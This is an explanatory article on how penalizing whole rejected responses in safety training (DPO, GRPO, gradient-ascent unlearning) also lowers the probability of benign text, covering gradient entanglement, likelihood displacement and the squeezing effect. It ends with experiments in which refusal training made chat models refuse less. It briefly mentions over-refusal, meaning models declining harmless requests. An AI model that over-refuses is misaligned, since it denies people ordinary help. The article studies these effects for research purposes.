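# Collateral damage from penalizing whole rejected responses in safety training

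## What it means to penalize a whole response

Safety training adjusts a language model to stop it from giving harmful answers, such as instructions for weapons or private information about real people. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, and much of it relies on examples of answers the model should not give. When a person or a second model labels an answer as bad, the training procedure changes the model's parameters to make that answer less probable. An update that lowers the probability of given text is called a *negative gradient*.

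The judgement usually covers the whole response, but the fault is often in one part of it. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, point out that a rejected response is rarely entirely wrong and may contain valid facts, correct intermediate calculations and phrasing that a good response would also need. A *whole-response penalty* is a negative gradient applied to all of a response's text because of a single judgement. *Benign content* is anything in a rejected response that nobody would want the model to stop producing. The penalty may make the model less likely to produce the benign content as well as the fault.

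### One label, two hundred updates

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a complete response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write as

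$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that one, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. Such products get tiny very fast: 200 tokens at a probability of 0.9 each come to less than one in a billion. Training therefore works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

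$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Suppose someone asks a model for a profile of a colleague, and the model writes 200 tokens. Of these, 180 give accurate public facts about the colleague's job, training and published work, and the other 20 give the colleague's home address. A reviewer correctly marks the response as unsafe, but the label doesn't show which tokens made it unsafe. Training then lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of all 200 tokens, so its gradient has one term for each token. In 180 of those terms, training pushes down the probability of a public fact, or the punctuation between facts, in the context where the model wrote it.

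*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced one of the algorithms below, puts the common training methods into a single form. Leaving out the averaging over data and length, each response contributes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters and $c_t$ is a coefficient. A positive $c_t$ raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. Under a whole-response penalty, $c_t$ is the same negative number for all 200 tokens.

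Tokens with equal coefficients can still move by different amounts. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the total push on the model's output scores is proportional to $2(1-p)$, a result that Dutulescu and colleagues use in building their method. A token at 0.99 gets a push of 0.02, and a token at 0.3 gets 1.4, seventy times as much. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) treat this as built-in protection for ordinary grammar, which is nearly certain in context and so should hardly change when a wrong answer is penalized.

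The benign text in the profile is only partly protected, as this example with invented numbers shows. If the 180 benign tokens have an average probability of 0.9 and the 20 address tokens average 0.3, the benign text receives 36 units of push and the address receives 28. If the model has memorized the address and its tokens average 0.95, the address receives only 2 units, while the benign text still receives 36. So when a model is confident about the harmful text, most of the correction can fall on the benign text. These figures describe pushes on output scores within one update, not lasting damage.

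### Where the penalty enters

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, learns from pairs. For each prompt the training data hold a *chosen response* and a *rejected response*, the better and the worse of two answers as a rater labelled them. For the profile, the chosen response might be a version without the address. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, minimize this loss:

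$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big].$$

The two terms inside it measure how far training has raised or lowered each response:

$$\hat r_w=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big],$$

$$\hat r_l=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y_w$ is the chosen response, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before this stage. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference.

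In the gradient of this loss, every token of the rejected response has the same coefficient, $-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$. At the first step the model equals its reference, so $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are both zero and all 200 tokens of the profile get $-\beta/2$. The coefficient shrinks as the model comes to separate the two responses. The only exception is a shared opening, where both responses use exactly the same words and the upward and downward pushes on those words cancel. From the first difference onwards, the pushes no longer cancel exactly because the contexts diverge.

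The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can improve while both become less probable. This drop in the chosen response's probability is called *likelihood displacement*. A related tendency, the *squeezing effect*, moves the lost probability towards whatever output the model already favoured.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method: the model writes its own answers during training and a reward scores them. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it for mathematics, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, describe it as widely used for safety. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The *advantage* of response $i$ is its reward relative to the group,

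$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. The left side has an index $t$ for the token and the right side has none: every token in the response gets the same value. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_{i,t}\big)\right]-\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

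Here $|y_i|$ is the response's length, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The clip function, with its small constant $\varepsilon$, limits how far one batch can move the model. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, penalizes drift from the reference model. The sign of the advantage sets the direction of the push, and none of these extra parts changes it, as Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*.

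Suppose the model writes eight profiles, six of them safe (reward 1) and two containing the address (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each safe profile gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each leaking one about −1.73. The original formula also divides by length, so an address token in a 200-token profile gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 20-token reply. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most software libraries now average over all the tokens in the group instead, which removes that dilution. With either method, every token in a given leaking profile gets the same penalty, whether it belongs to a public fact or the street name.

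Because the advantage is relative, an unsafe response does not always receive a penalty. If all eight profiles leak the address, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Chen and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with this kind of binary reward, found that every response was unsafe in half of the eight-response groups. With graded rewards, an unsafe response that scores above its group's average gets a positive advantage, which makes the address more probable along with the facts around it.

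*DeepSeekMath* also tried a finer signal, process supervision, in which a second model scores each reasoning step, so that tokens in different steps receive different advantages. Safety rewards tend to be coarser. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward that OpenAI used for GPT-5 as a product $r=h\cdot s$, where $h$ rates the answer's helpfulness and $s$ its safety, each between 0 and 1. A severe violation sets $s$ to zero. If the address counts as severe, the profile's reward is zero, however good its other 180 tokens are, and an algorithm that compares it with better-scoring answers will make the whole profile less likely.

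*Unlearning* means training a model to lose specified knowledge or text while keeping the rest, and its simplest form, gradient ascent, has the barest objective of all. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, take the ordinary loss for learning a text,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

and maximize it where normal training would minimize it. In this formula $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the tokens of the text to forget, $x_{<t}$ are those before position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for the next token. The coefficient is −1 on every token, with no chosen response to pull the other way. The loss also has no ceiling, since $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, a weakness that a later method called negative preference optimization addresses.

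Jang and colleagues had cases like the running example in mind. They cite the chatbot Iruda, whose makers faced a lawsuit after it produced the exact home addresses and bank account numbers of real people. The texts they made models forget were each 200 tokens long. On larger models, they saw little or no loss in performance across nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks, though forgetting many texts at once did substantial harm. Those benchmarks test general ability, so they would not show whether a model had also forgotten a harmless sentence next to a phone number it was made to forget.

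Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, covers several objectives. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the supervised form, in which the data are pairs of a toxic prompt and a refusal. Training raises the probability of the refusal, and there is no whole-response penalty because there is no rejected response. Other answers do lose probability, since the probabilities at each step must add up to one, but the procedure never computes a gradient on the text of a leaked profile. Similarly, in OpenAI's supervised stage, Yuan and colleagues use a judge model to filter unsafe answers out of the data, so the model never trains on them, either to raise or to lower their probability.

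Refusal training penalizes rejected responses only when developers add preference pairs or reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues, for instance, used preference pairs to train models to refuse unsafe prompts. If a model with only supervised refusal training starts refusing harmless requests, which is called *over-refusal*, negative gradients on rejected responses cannot be the cause.

### How the whole response became the unit

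The side effect was reported before DPO existed. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, made a list of 500 malicious sentences, searched for inputs that would make small dialogue models produce them, and lowered the probability of each sentence as a whole. On a dataset of Ubuntu conversations, this cut the share of listed sentences that some input could trigger from 16.4% to zero. But words that appeared often in the list were also penalized heavily, and some ended up with low probability in ordinary text. He and Glass then exempted six common words and the end-of-sentence marker, so that in "i hate you", only "hate" still received the negative gradient.

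A few months later Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, set out a more selective penalty. Their target was repetition: in the text their baseline model wrote, 43% of short word sequences were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. For each position $t$ they chose a set $\mathcal{C}^t$ of unwanted tokens and added the loss

$$-\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}^t}\log\big(1-p_\theta(c\mid x_{<t})\big),$$

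which falls as the unwanted tokens become less probable. They applied it at the token level, to words that had already occurred in the passage, and at the sequence level, to continuations that the model had written itself. Even at the sequence level it penalized only tokens inside a repeated phrase. A computer can find a repeated phrase without help, and that made the selectivity cheap. Finding the unsafe 20 tokens in a profile takes judgement.

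Later methods mostly stopped trying to locate the fault. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) penalizes every token in sequences labeled negative, including toxic replies, by contrasting each token with one that the model ranks highly. By then, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had made comparisons between complete answers a common kind of training data, partly because raters often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. RLHF needed a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning stage. DPO turned the same comparisons into a single loss on the model, and whole-response comparison became routine. Dutulescu and colleagues note that most DPO variants still treat the entire response as the unit.

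### Why train on bad answers at all

Developers could avoid the problem by training only on good answers, but good answers don't show a model much of what it should avoid. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned a model on correct answers to school science questions and found that plausible wrong answers barely lost probability. They then trained a second copy on wrong answers and scored each option by the difference between the two copies. Accuracy rose from 66% with correct answers alone to 81%. Their setup covers only multiple-choice questions, and the wrong answers are used only to train a separate copy to imitate them. The result is therefore evidence that bad examples carry information, but it doesn't show what a negative gradient does to the model that receives it.

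Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model only by penalizing its wrong solutions. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.3% that GRPO reached by also rewarding correct solutions. When Deng and colleagues removed the negative gradients from GRPO, average performance dropped by 1.3%. Both results come from mathematics, where a checker can verify the final answer, so the effects may not be the same size in safety training.

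*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) lists several ways to use a bad answer without penalizing it, including placing it in the prompt as a warning and having a stronger model rewrite it into a correct one. Developers who do penalize bad answers have a reason to prefer ones that are nearly right, because Hamdan and Yuret found that their model learned more from near misses than from irrelevant answers. But near misses, such as a profile that is nine tenths sound, also contain the most benign content that the penalty could suppress.

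## How the penalty reaches benign content

In DPO, the chosen and rejected responses often contain much of the same text. In the running example, the public facts about the colleague appear in both profiles, in identical or similar words, and training pushes their probability up in the chosen profile and down in the rejected one. Both pushes change the same parameters, so training on one response also affects the other. Researchers have mostly measured the effect on the chosen response, because its probability should rise and is easy to track.

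### One update, two gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what a single DPO update does to each response. Let $g_w=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest. Let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected response. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by

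$$\Delta\theta=C\,(g_w-g_l),\qquad C=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w).$$

For a small step, any log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with $\Delta\theta$. This gives

$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_l\approx C\,\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

In *gradient entanglement*, the change in each response's probability depends on the other response's gradient. The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ measures how much the two gradients point in the same direction. If it is zero, the chosen response's probability rises and the rejected one's falls, as intended. If it is large and positive, the penalty on the rejected response also pushes the chosen one's probability down, and the reward for the chosen response also pushes the rejected one's up.

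Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap between the two log-probabilities changes by about $C\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative. So the loss improves in each of these cases:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Size of the inner product |
|---|---|---|
| rises | falls | no larger than either squared norm |
| falls | falls further | between $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ and a larger $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ |
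| rises further | rises | between $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ and a larger $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ |

Joint increases are also a safety problem, because a model can favour the profile without the address by a growing margin while the profile with the address also becomes more likely. Yuan and colleagues saw both joint increases and joint decreases when they trained models on a summarization dataset. DPO usually produced joint decreases, because the rejected response tended to have the larger gradient.

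An example with invented numbers shows how benign text can cause a joint fall. Suppose a model has just two parameters, and set $C=1$. The chosen gradient is $(1,\,0)$. The rejected gradient is the sum of a benign part from the public facts, $(1.6,\,0)$, and a harmful part from the address, $(-0.1,\,1.323)$. Together they make $(1.5,\,1.323)$, with a squared norm of 4. The inner product with the chosen gradient is 1.5, which lies between 1 and 4, so both responses fall. The update is $(1,\,0)-(1.5,\,1.323)=(-0.5,\,-1.323)$. If training penalizes only the harmful part, the update is $(1.1,\,-1.323)$ instead. The inner products of each update with the three gradients are:

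| Change in log-probability | Penalty on the whole response | Penalty on the harmful part only |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −0.5 | +1.1 |
| Benign part | −0.8 | +1.76 |
| Harmful part | −1.7 | −1.86 |

Under the full penalty, the public facts become less likely even though training on the chosen response raises their probability. The entanglement comes entirely from the benign part, whose gradient has an inner product of 1.6 with the chosen gradient, compared with −0.1 for the harmful part. Penalizing the facts doesn't help remove the address, because the benign and harmful gradients point in slightly opposite directions. If they pointed the same way, the benign penalty would speed up the removal, and dropping it would make the model somewhat less safe. The example is only an illustration, so it can't show which of these situations is common in real models.

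Yuan and colleagues measured gradients in a simple task, using DPO to train GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer had the correct label and the rejected answer had the opposite one. When the answer was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely. When the word "sentiment" followed the label, the chosen answer became less likely, and with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement" its likelihood fell further. The gradients of the whole chosen and rejected answers had a positive similarity that grew with the length of the ending. At the level of single tokens, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while those for the identical words around them were far more alike, some of them almost parallel. The inner product for whole responses can therefore be large and positive even when the inner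 product for the tokens that carry the judgement is small or negative. Based on this, they proposed sparse preference optimization, which would contrast only the significant tokens.

For the answers with endings, the formula wrongly predicted that the chosen answer's probability would rise, because the inner product never exceeded the chosen gradient's squared norm. The theory ordered the answer formats correctly, but its threshold was wrong. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation is too loose.

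Penalizing a whole rejected response can do harm even when its ending is identical to that of the chosen response. Suppose the two responses differ in one token in the middle. Training pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. These pushes cancel on the shared opening, and the chosen response gains at the differing token. The words after that token are the same in both responses, but they follow different contexts. Yuan and colleagues assume that these shared words are a little more probable after the chosen token than after the rejected one. A less probable token has a larger gradient, so the downward push on each shared word is slightly stronger than the upward push.

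Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each word of the ending has probability 0.9 after the chosen token and 0.8 after the rejected one, with a single alternative taking the rest. If the pushes carry over in full from one context to the other, a step of size 1 lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 0.02 for each shared word. The same step raises the chosen token's log-probability by 1 if the two differing tokens start out equally likely, so an ending of 50 words cancels the gain.

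These small effects add up because benign tokens are numerous. *ConfPO* (2025) measured the gradient of every token during preference training and found a long-tailed distribution, with consistently smaller gradients for tokens the model considered likely. Common words still contribute to the overlap between the chosen and rejected responses. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared the gradients of the two responses during a DPO run and found that leaving out frequent tokens lowered their average similarity at every checkpoint. The paper offers this as a diagnostic, not as a general cure for entanglement.

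The same algebra covers losses that treat the two responses unequally. If a loss multiplies the chosen gradient by $d_w$ and the rejected one by $d_l$, the chosen response rises when

$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\le\frac{d_w}{d_l}\lVert g_w\rVert^2.$$

Adding a term that directly rewards the chosen response increases $d_w$ and makes this condition easier to satisfy. In the summarization runs, all four methods with such a term (CPO, DPOP, RRHF and SLiC-HF) raised the chosen response's probability. However, a larger $d_w$ also makes it harder to lower the rejected response's probability, which falls only if the inner product is at most $(d_l/d_w)\lVert g_l\rVert^2$. The extra term also makes some later results hard to interpret. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the decline of chosen responses was largely absent in its DPO runs, but the loss included this kind of term throughout,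 and the study did not test DPO without it.

### How far a push travels

The calculation with the shared ending assumed that a push in one context carries over in full to another. How much carries over depends on how similarly the model represents the two contexts. A language model turns the prompt and the response so far into a vector, the *hidden embedding* $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary also has a vector, its *unembedding* $W_z$, and the model scores $z$ as the next token by the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

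Suppose training penalizes token $v$ in a context with hidden embedding $h'$, and consider only the unembeddings. A step of size $\epsilon$ changes them by

$$\Delta W_z=-\epsilon\,\big(\mathbf 1[z=v]-p'_z\big)\,h',$$

where $\mathbf 1[z=v]$ is 1 for the penalized token and 0 for all others, and $p'_z$ is the probability of $z$ in that context. In another context, with hidden embedding $h$, the score of $z$ then changes by

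$$-\epsilon\,\big(\mathbf 1[z=v]-p'_z\big)\,\langle h',h\rangle.$$

The push that reaches benign content is the original push multiplied by the inner product of the two hidden embeddings. If the rejected and chosen profiles are both halfway through a list of publications, their hidden embeddings will probably be close, and most of the penalty will carry over to the chosen profile. If the embeddings are at right angles, none of it will. The rest of the network also transmits pushes, but how much depends on a more complicated measure of similarity.

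Razin and colleagues used this geometry to predict which preference pairs would cause likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen response's probability. For a prompt $x$ they define the *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES, as

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle\sum_{k}h_{x,y_{w,<k}},\ \sum_{k'}h_{x,y_{l,<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\sum_{k}h_{x,y_{w,<k}}\Big\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_{x,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen response. The sums run over all positions in each response. A higher score predicts a larger fall. Like the entanglement condition, the formula subtracts the chosen side's squared norm from an inner product, but it uses summed hidden embeddings instead of gradients.

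The CHES score simplifies a longer formula in which every pair of positions has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. These coefficients depend on which tokens the responses contain and how probable they are. Razin and colleagues found them mostly positive across the models and datasets they checked, and set them all to one. CHES therefore compares the contexts but does not account for whether the next tokens agree or contrast, although that difference was decisive in the sentiment task.

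The CHES score, which measures how similar the chosen and rejected responses are in the model's own representation, predicts well whether training will lower the chosen response's probability. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, by CHES score and trained models separately on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest. The order of the subsets by score exactly matched their order by change in the chosen responses' probability, which rose with low-scoring pairs and fell severely with high-scoring ones. Edit distance, which counts the word changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the falls. Similarity in the model's representation is therefore what matters, and the sentiment task's lesson that shared words cause trouble does not extend to a rule about surface wording.

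For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the CHES score. This means CHES partly measures length. Razin and colleagues used a length-normalized version to filter safety data in an experiment where training on pairs of refusals had made models refuse less.

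Displacement can occur even with one-token answers. Yuan and colleagues proved that it can't happen with such answers if the hidden embeddings are frozen and the model is evenly split between several candidate tokens. Razin and colleagues trained ordinary models, whose hidden embeddings do change, on a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

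Their explanation is that "No" and "Never" have similar unembeddings, so moving the hidden embedding away from "Never" also moves it away from "No". The hidden embedding moves along the difference between the two unembeddings, which cancels most of what they share, including much of their common meaning. What remains can happen to point towards "Yes". When "Yes" was the chosen token and "No" the rejected one, the probability of "Yes" also fell, from 0.96 to 0.27, but the notable gains went to other spellings of "yes". Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when it leads to equally good answers like these, and catastrophic when it leads to much worse ones. A drop in the chosen response's probability therefore doesn't prove damage, but it is a reason to look further.

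Measurements on text that never appeared in training give more direct evidence that penalties spread to other responses. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen and rejected responses. The probability of the rejected response fell faster than that of its rephrasings, which were not penalized themselves, and the probability of those rephrasings fell faster than that of the chosen response's rephrasings. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls such influence between related responses "semantic spillover" and suggests it as a possible cause of displacement.

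### Where the lost probability goes

Similarity to the rejected response can't fully explain how the penalty spreads, though. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, none of the tracked responses gained probability during DPO, including those that didn't particularly resemble the rejected one. They traced the missing probability to the *squeezing effect*, in which it shifts to the model's most likely output.

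The effect follows from the softmax. When training penalizes a token with a step of size 1, that token's score falls by one minus its probability, and every other token's score rises by that token's own probability. Likely tokens therefore get the biggest boost. Take four candidates for the next word with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and penalize the last. The scores change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its score change, and rescaling so that they add up to one, gives this result:

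| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.70 | 0.803 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.139 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.056 |
| Penalized | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The penalized token had almost no probability to lose, so more than nine tenths of the most likely token's gain came from the second and third tokens, which nobody had criticized. In the profile, these could be good ways to continue a sentence that the rejected response continued with a street name. The penalty can therefore harm benign content that appears in no rejected response. Whether the new distribution is safer depends on the most likely token, which nobody chose during training or assessed during labelling.

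If the penalty instead falls on the most likely token, the same step changes the four probabilities to about 0.595, 0.280, 0.113 and 0.012, and every other token gains. Ren and Sutherland proved that, under a negative gradient alone, the penalized token always falls and the most likely of the other tokens always rises. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on the starting probabilities. If all tokens are equally likely, the lost probability spreads evenly. If one token already dominates, the remaining tokens tend to fall, and they fall more when the penalized token was already unlikely.

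The source of the rejected responses therefore matters. Responses written by another model or a human often consist of text that the model in training finds unlikely, and penalizing such text causes the strongest squeezing. Responses that the model has just generated usually contain more likely tokens.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the missing probability by going through each chosen response and recording, at every position, the log-probability of the token the model rated most likely. The sum of these values is the log-likelihood of the greedy response. It rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, while the log-likelihoods of the other tracked responses fell. It also rose faster than the chosen response's log-likelihood did in ordinary supervised training, which went from −130 to −90. At each position the preceding words came from the chosen response, so the greedy response is not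 an answer that the model wrote freely. The rise means that the model became much more certain of its top choice at each position. It doesn't measure what a user would see, though Ren and Sutherland suggest that such certainty could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

An experiment by Ren and Sutherland supports this explanation. Before DPO, they trained one model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses, so the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when the penalty began. During DPO, the probabilities of other responses then fell more slowly, and the probability of the greedy response rose less. After four epochs of DPO, this model's answers were preferred to a normally trained model's 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% of the time with Claude.

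Later work has mostly refined the point about unlikely text. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that penalties are fundamental to preference learning but do harm when they continue after the rejected response has become extremely improbable. By then, further suppression teaches the model little but still moves probability around. The paper reproduces the pattern in multiclass logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, so the cause is not specific to language. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) attributes squeezing to the way penalties enlarge the residuals, the gaps between the model's probabilities and the training target, along directions where the loss curves sharply.

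When training rewards a token, the push on the scores fades as the token approaches certainty, but when it penalizes a token, the push grows as the token becomes rarer, unless the loss shrinks the penalty's coefficient. DPO shrinks this coefficient based on the gap between the two responses rather than on how improbable the rejected one has become.

Luo and colleagues use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably, but it is more useful to distinguish them. Displacement is a drop in the probability of the chosen response, and entanglement can cause it without any squeezing. Squeezing describes where the probability taken from a penalized response goes, and it can also occur in unlearning, where there is no chosen response.

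### From one update to a whole training run

These derivations simplify training a great deal. Yuan and colleagues consider one small step on one pair. In their squeezing proof, Ren and Sutherland update only the final layer, so the hidden embeddings stay fixed. They also leave out the chosen response's upward push, which cancels the penalty wherever the two contexts are identical. Razin and colleagues let the hidden embeddings change but treat each one as a free parameter, as if no network connected them, and describe only the instantaneous rate of change. In practice, training takes thousands of steps on different pairs, and their effects could cancel or accumulate.

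Under DPO, declines in the probability of chosen responses appear to accumulate. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that the probability of the chosen response rose slowly at first and then declined, while that of the rejected response fell throughout training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) followed individual chosen responses over four epochs. Of those that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. The share was 4.21% with a modified loss that holds a chosen response closer to the reference model the further its probability falls. Persistent decline therefore depends on the loss as well as the data.

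The evidence for squeezing is more mixed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, point out that earlier measurements tracked the combined effect of rewards and penalties, so they could not show which was responsible. The researchers collect the final model's answers to held-out prompts, then calculate at earlier checkpoints whether the penalty part of the update alone moves the model towards or away from those answers. If squeezing steers training, the penalty part should consistently move the model towards them.

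It did so in negative preference optimization, an unlearning method that has only penalties. In DPO, by contrast, the rewards for chosen responses drove the model towards its final answers on prompts like those in the training data, while the penalties had no clear steering effect there. On prompts from another, related dataset, the penalties pushed the model away from its final answers early in training and towards them later. Wang and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from a single update to a full run can mislead. When they removed the penalties from early DPO training, the model's win rate fell, so penalties that seem to push the model the wrong way can still be useful.

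This correction is limited because the method only tests what shaped the model's final answers. It would miss a benign alternative that lost most of its probability but was never the model's top answer. The findings therefore weaken the claim that squeezing explains how DPO models end up behaving, but they don't show how much benign content loses probability during training.

The disagreement is sharper for reinforcement learning. *SPS* (2026) describes squeezing in GRPO. Penalties on improbable tokens increase the softmax's total, which lowers nearly all the other probabilities, and the model's answers become less diverse. Wang and colleagues found the opposite tendency in a GRPO run on function calling. The rewards moved the model towards its final answers, while the penalties mostly pushed it away from them, which is consistent with preserving alternatives. The softmax allows both outcomes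 because a sampled response contains mostly likely tokens, where a penalty can spread probability out, and a few unlikely ones, where it concentrates probability on the most likely token. The balance between these effects can differ from task to task. Rewards can also reduce diversity, because they sharpen the distribution even without a penalty.

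## Keeping refusal training from weakening refusals

In the running example, 20 of the rejected profile's 200 tokens deserved a penalty. Refusal training can also go wrong when nothing in the rejected response deserves one. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models on preference pairs meant to make them refuse unsafe requests more often. Most of the rejected responses were themselves refusals, and both models ended up refusing less often.

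### Preferring "No" to "Never"

The one-token experiments from the previous section show this failure on the smallest scale. Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned each model for one epoch on 1,000 statements. The target answer was a word such as "No", "Never" or "Maybe" if the statement endorsed the idea that the ends justify the means, and a word such as "Yes" or "Sure" otherwise. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one pair of words.

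"No" and "Never" are both safe answers to a statement that endorses that idea, yet training OLMo-1B to prefer one to the other temporarily made "Yes" more likely. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average across the eight runs in which the loss fell at every step. By step 25, nearly all the probability had moved to " no" and " No", which are the same answer with a space in front, so checking only the finished model would have missed the increase.

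Other models behaved similarly. In Gemma-2B, trained on the same pair, the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44 while "yes" and "Yeah" gained. Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", and the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39 while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. The initial fine-tuning seems to matter. When Razin and colleagues skipped it, the chosen words still lost probability, but the opposite answer gained notably only in Gemma-2B. Reversals also occurred with identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses.

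### When both responses are refusals

The larger experiment used 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests, each wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were preferred. If both responses had the same label, a separate reward model chose the preferred one. Razin and colleagues then ran one epoch of DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing. The training set had about 370 pairs, enough for roughly a dozen updates in batches of 32.

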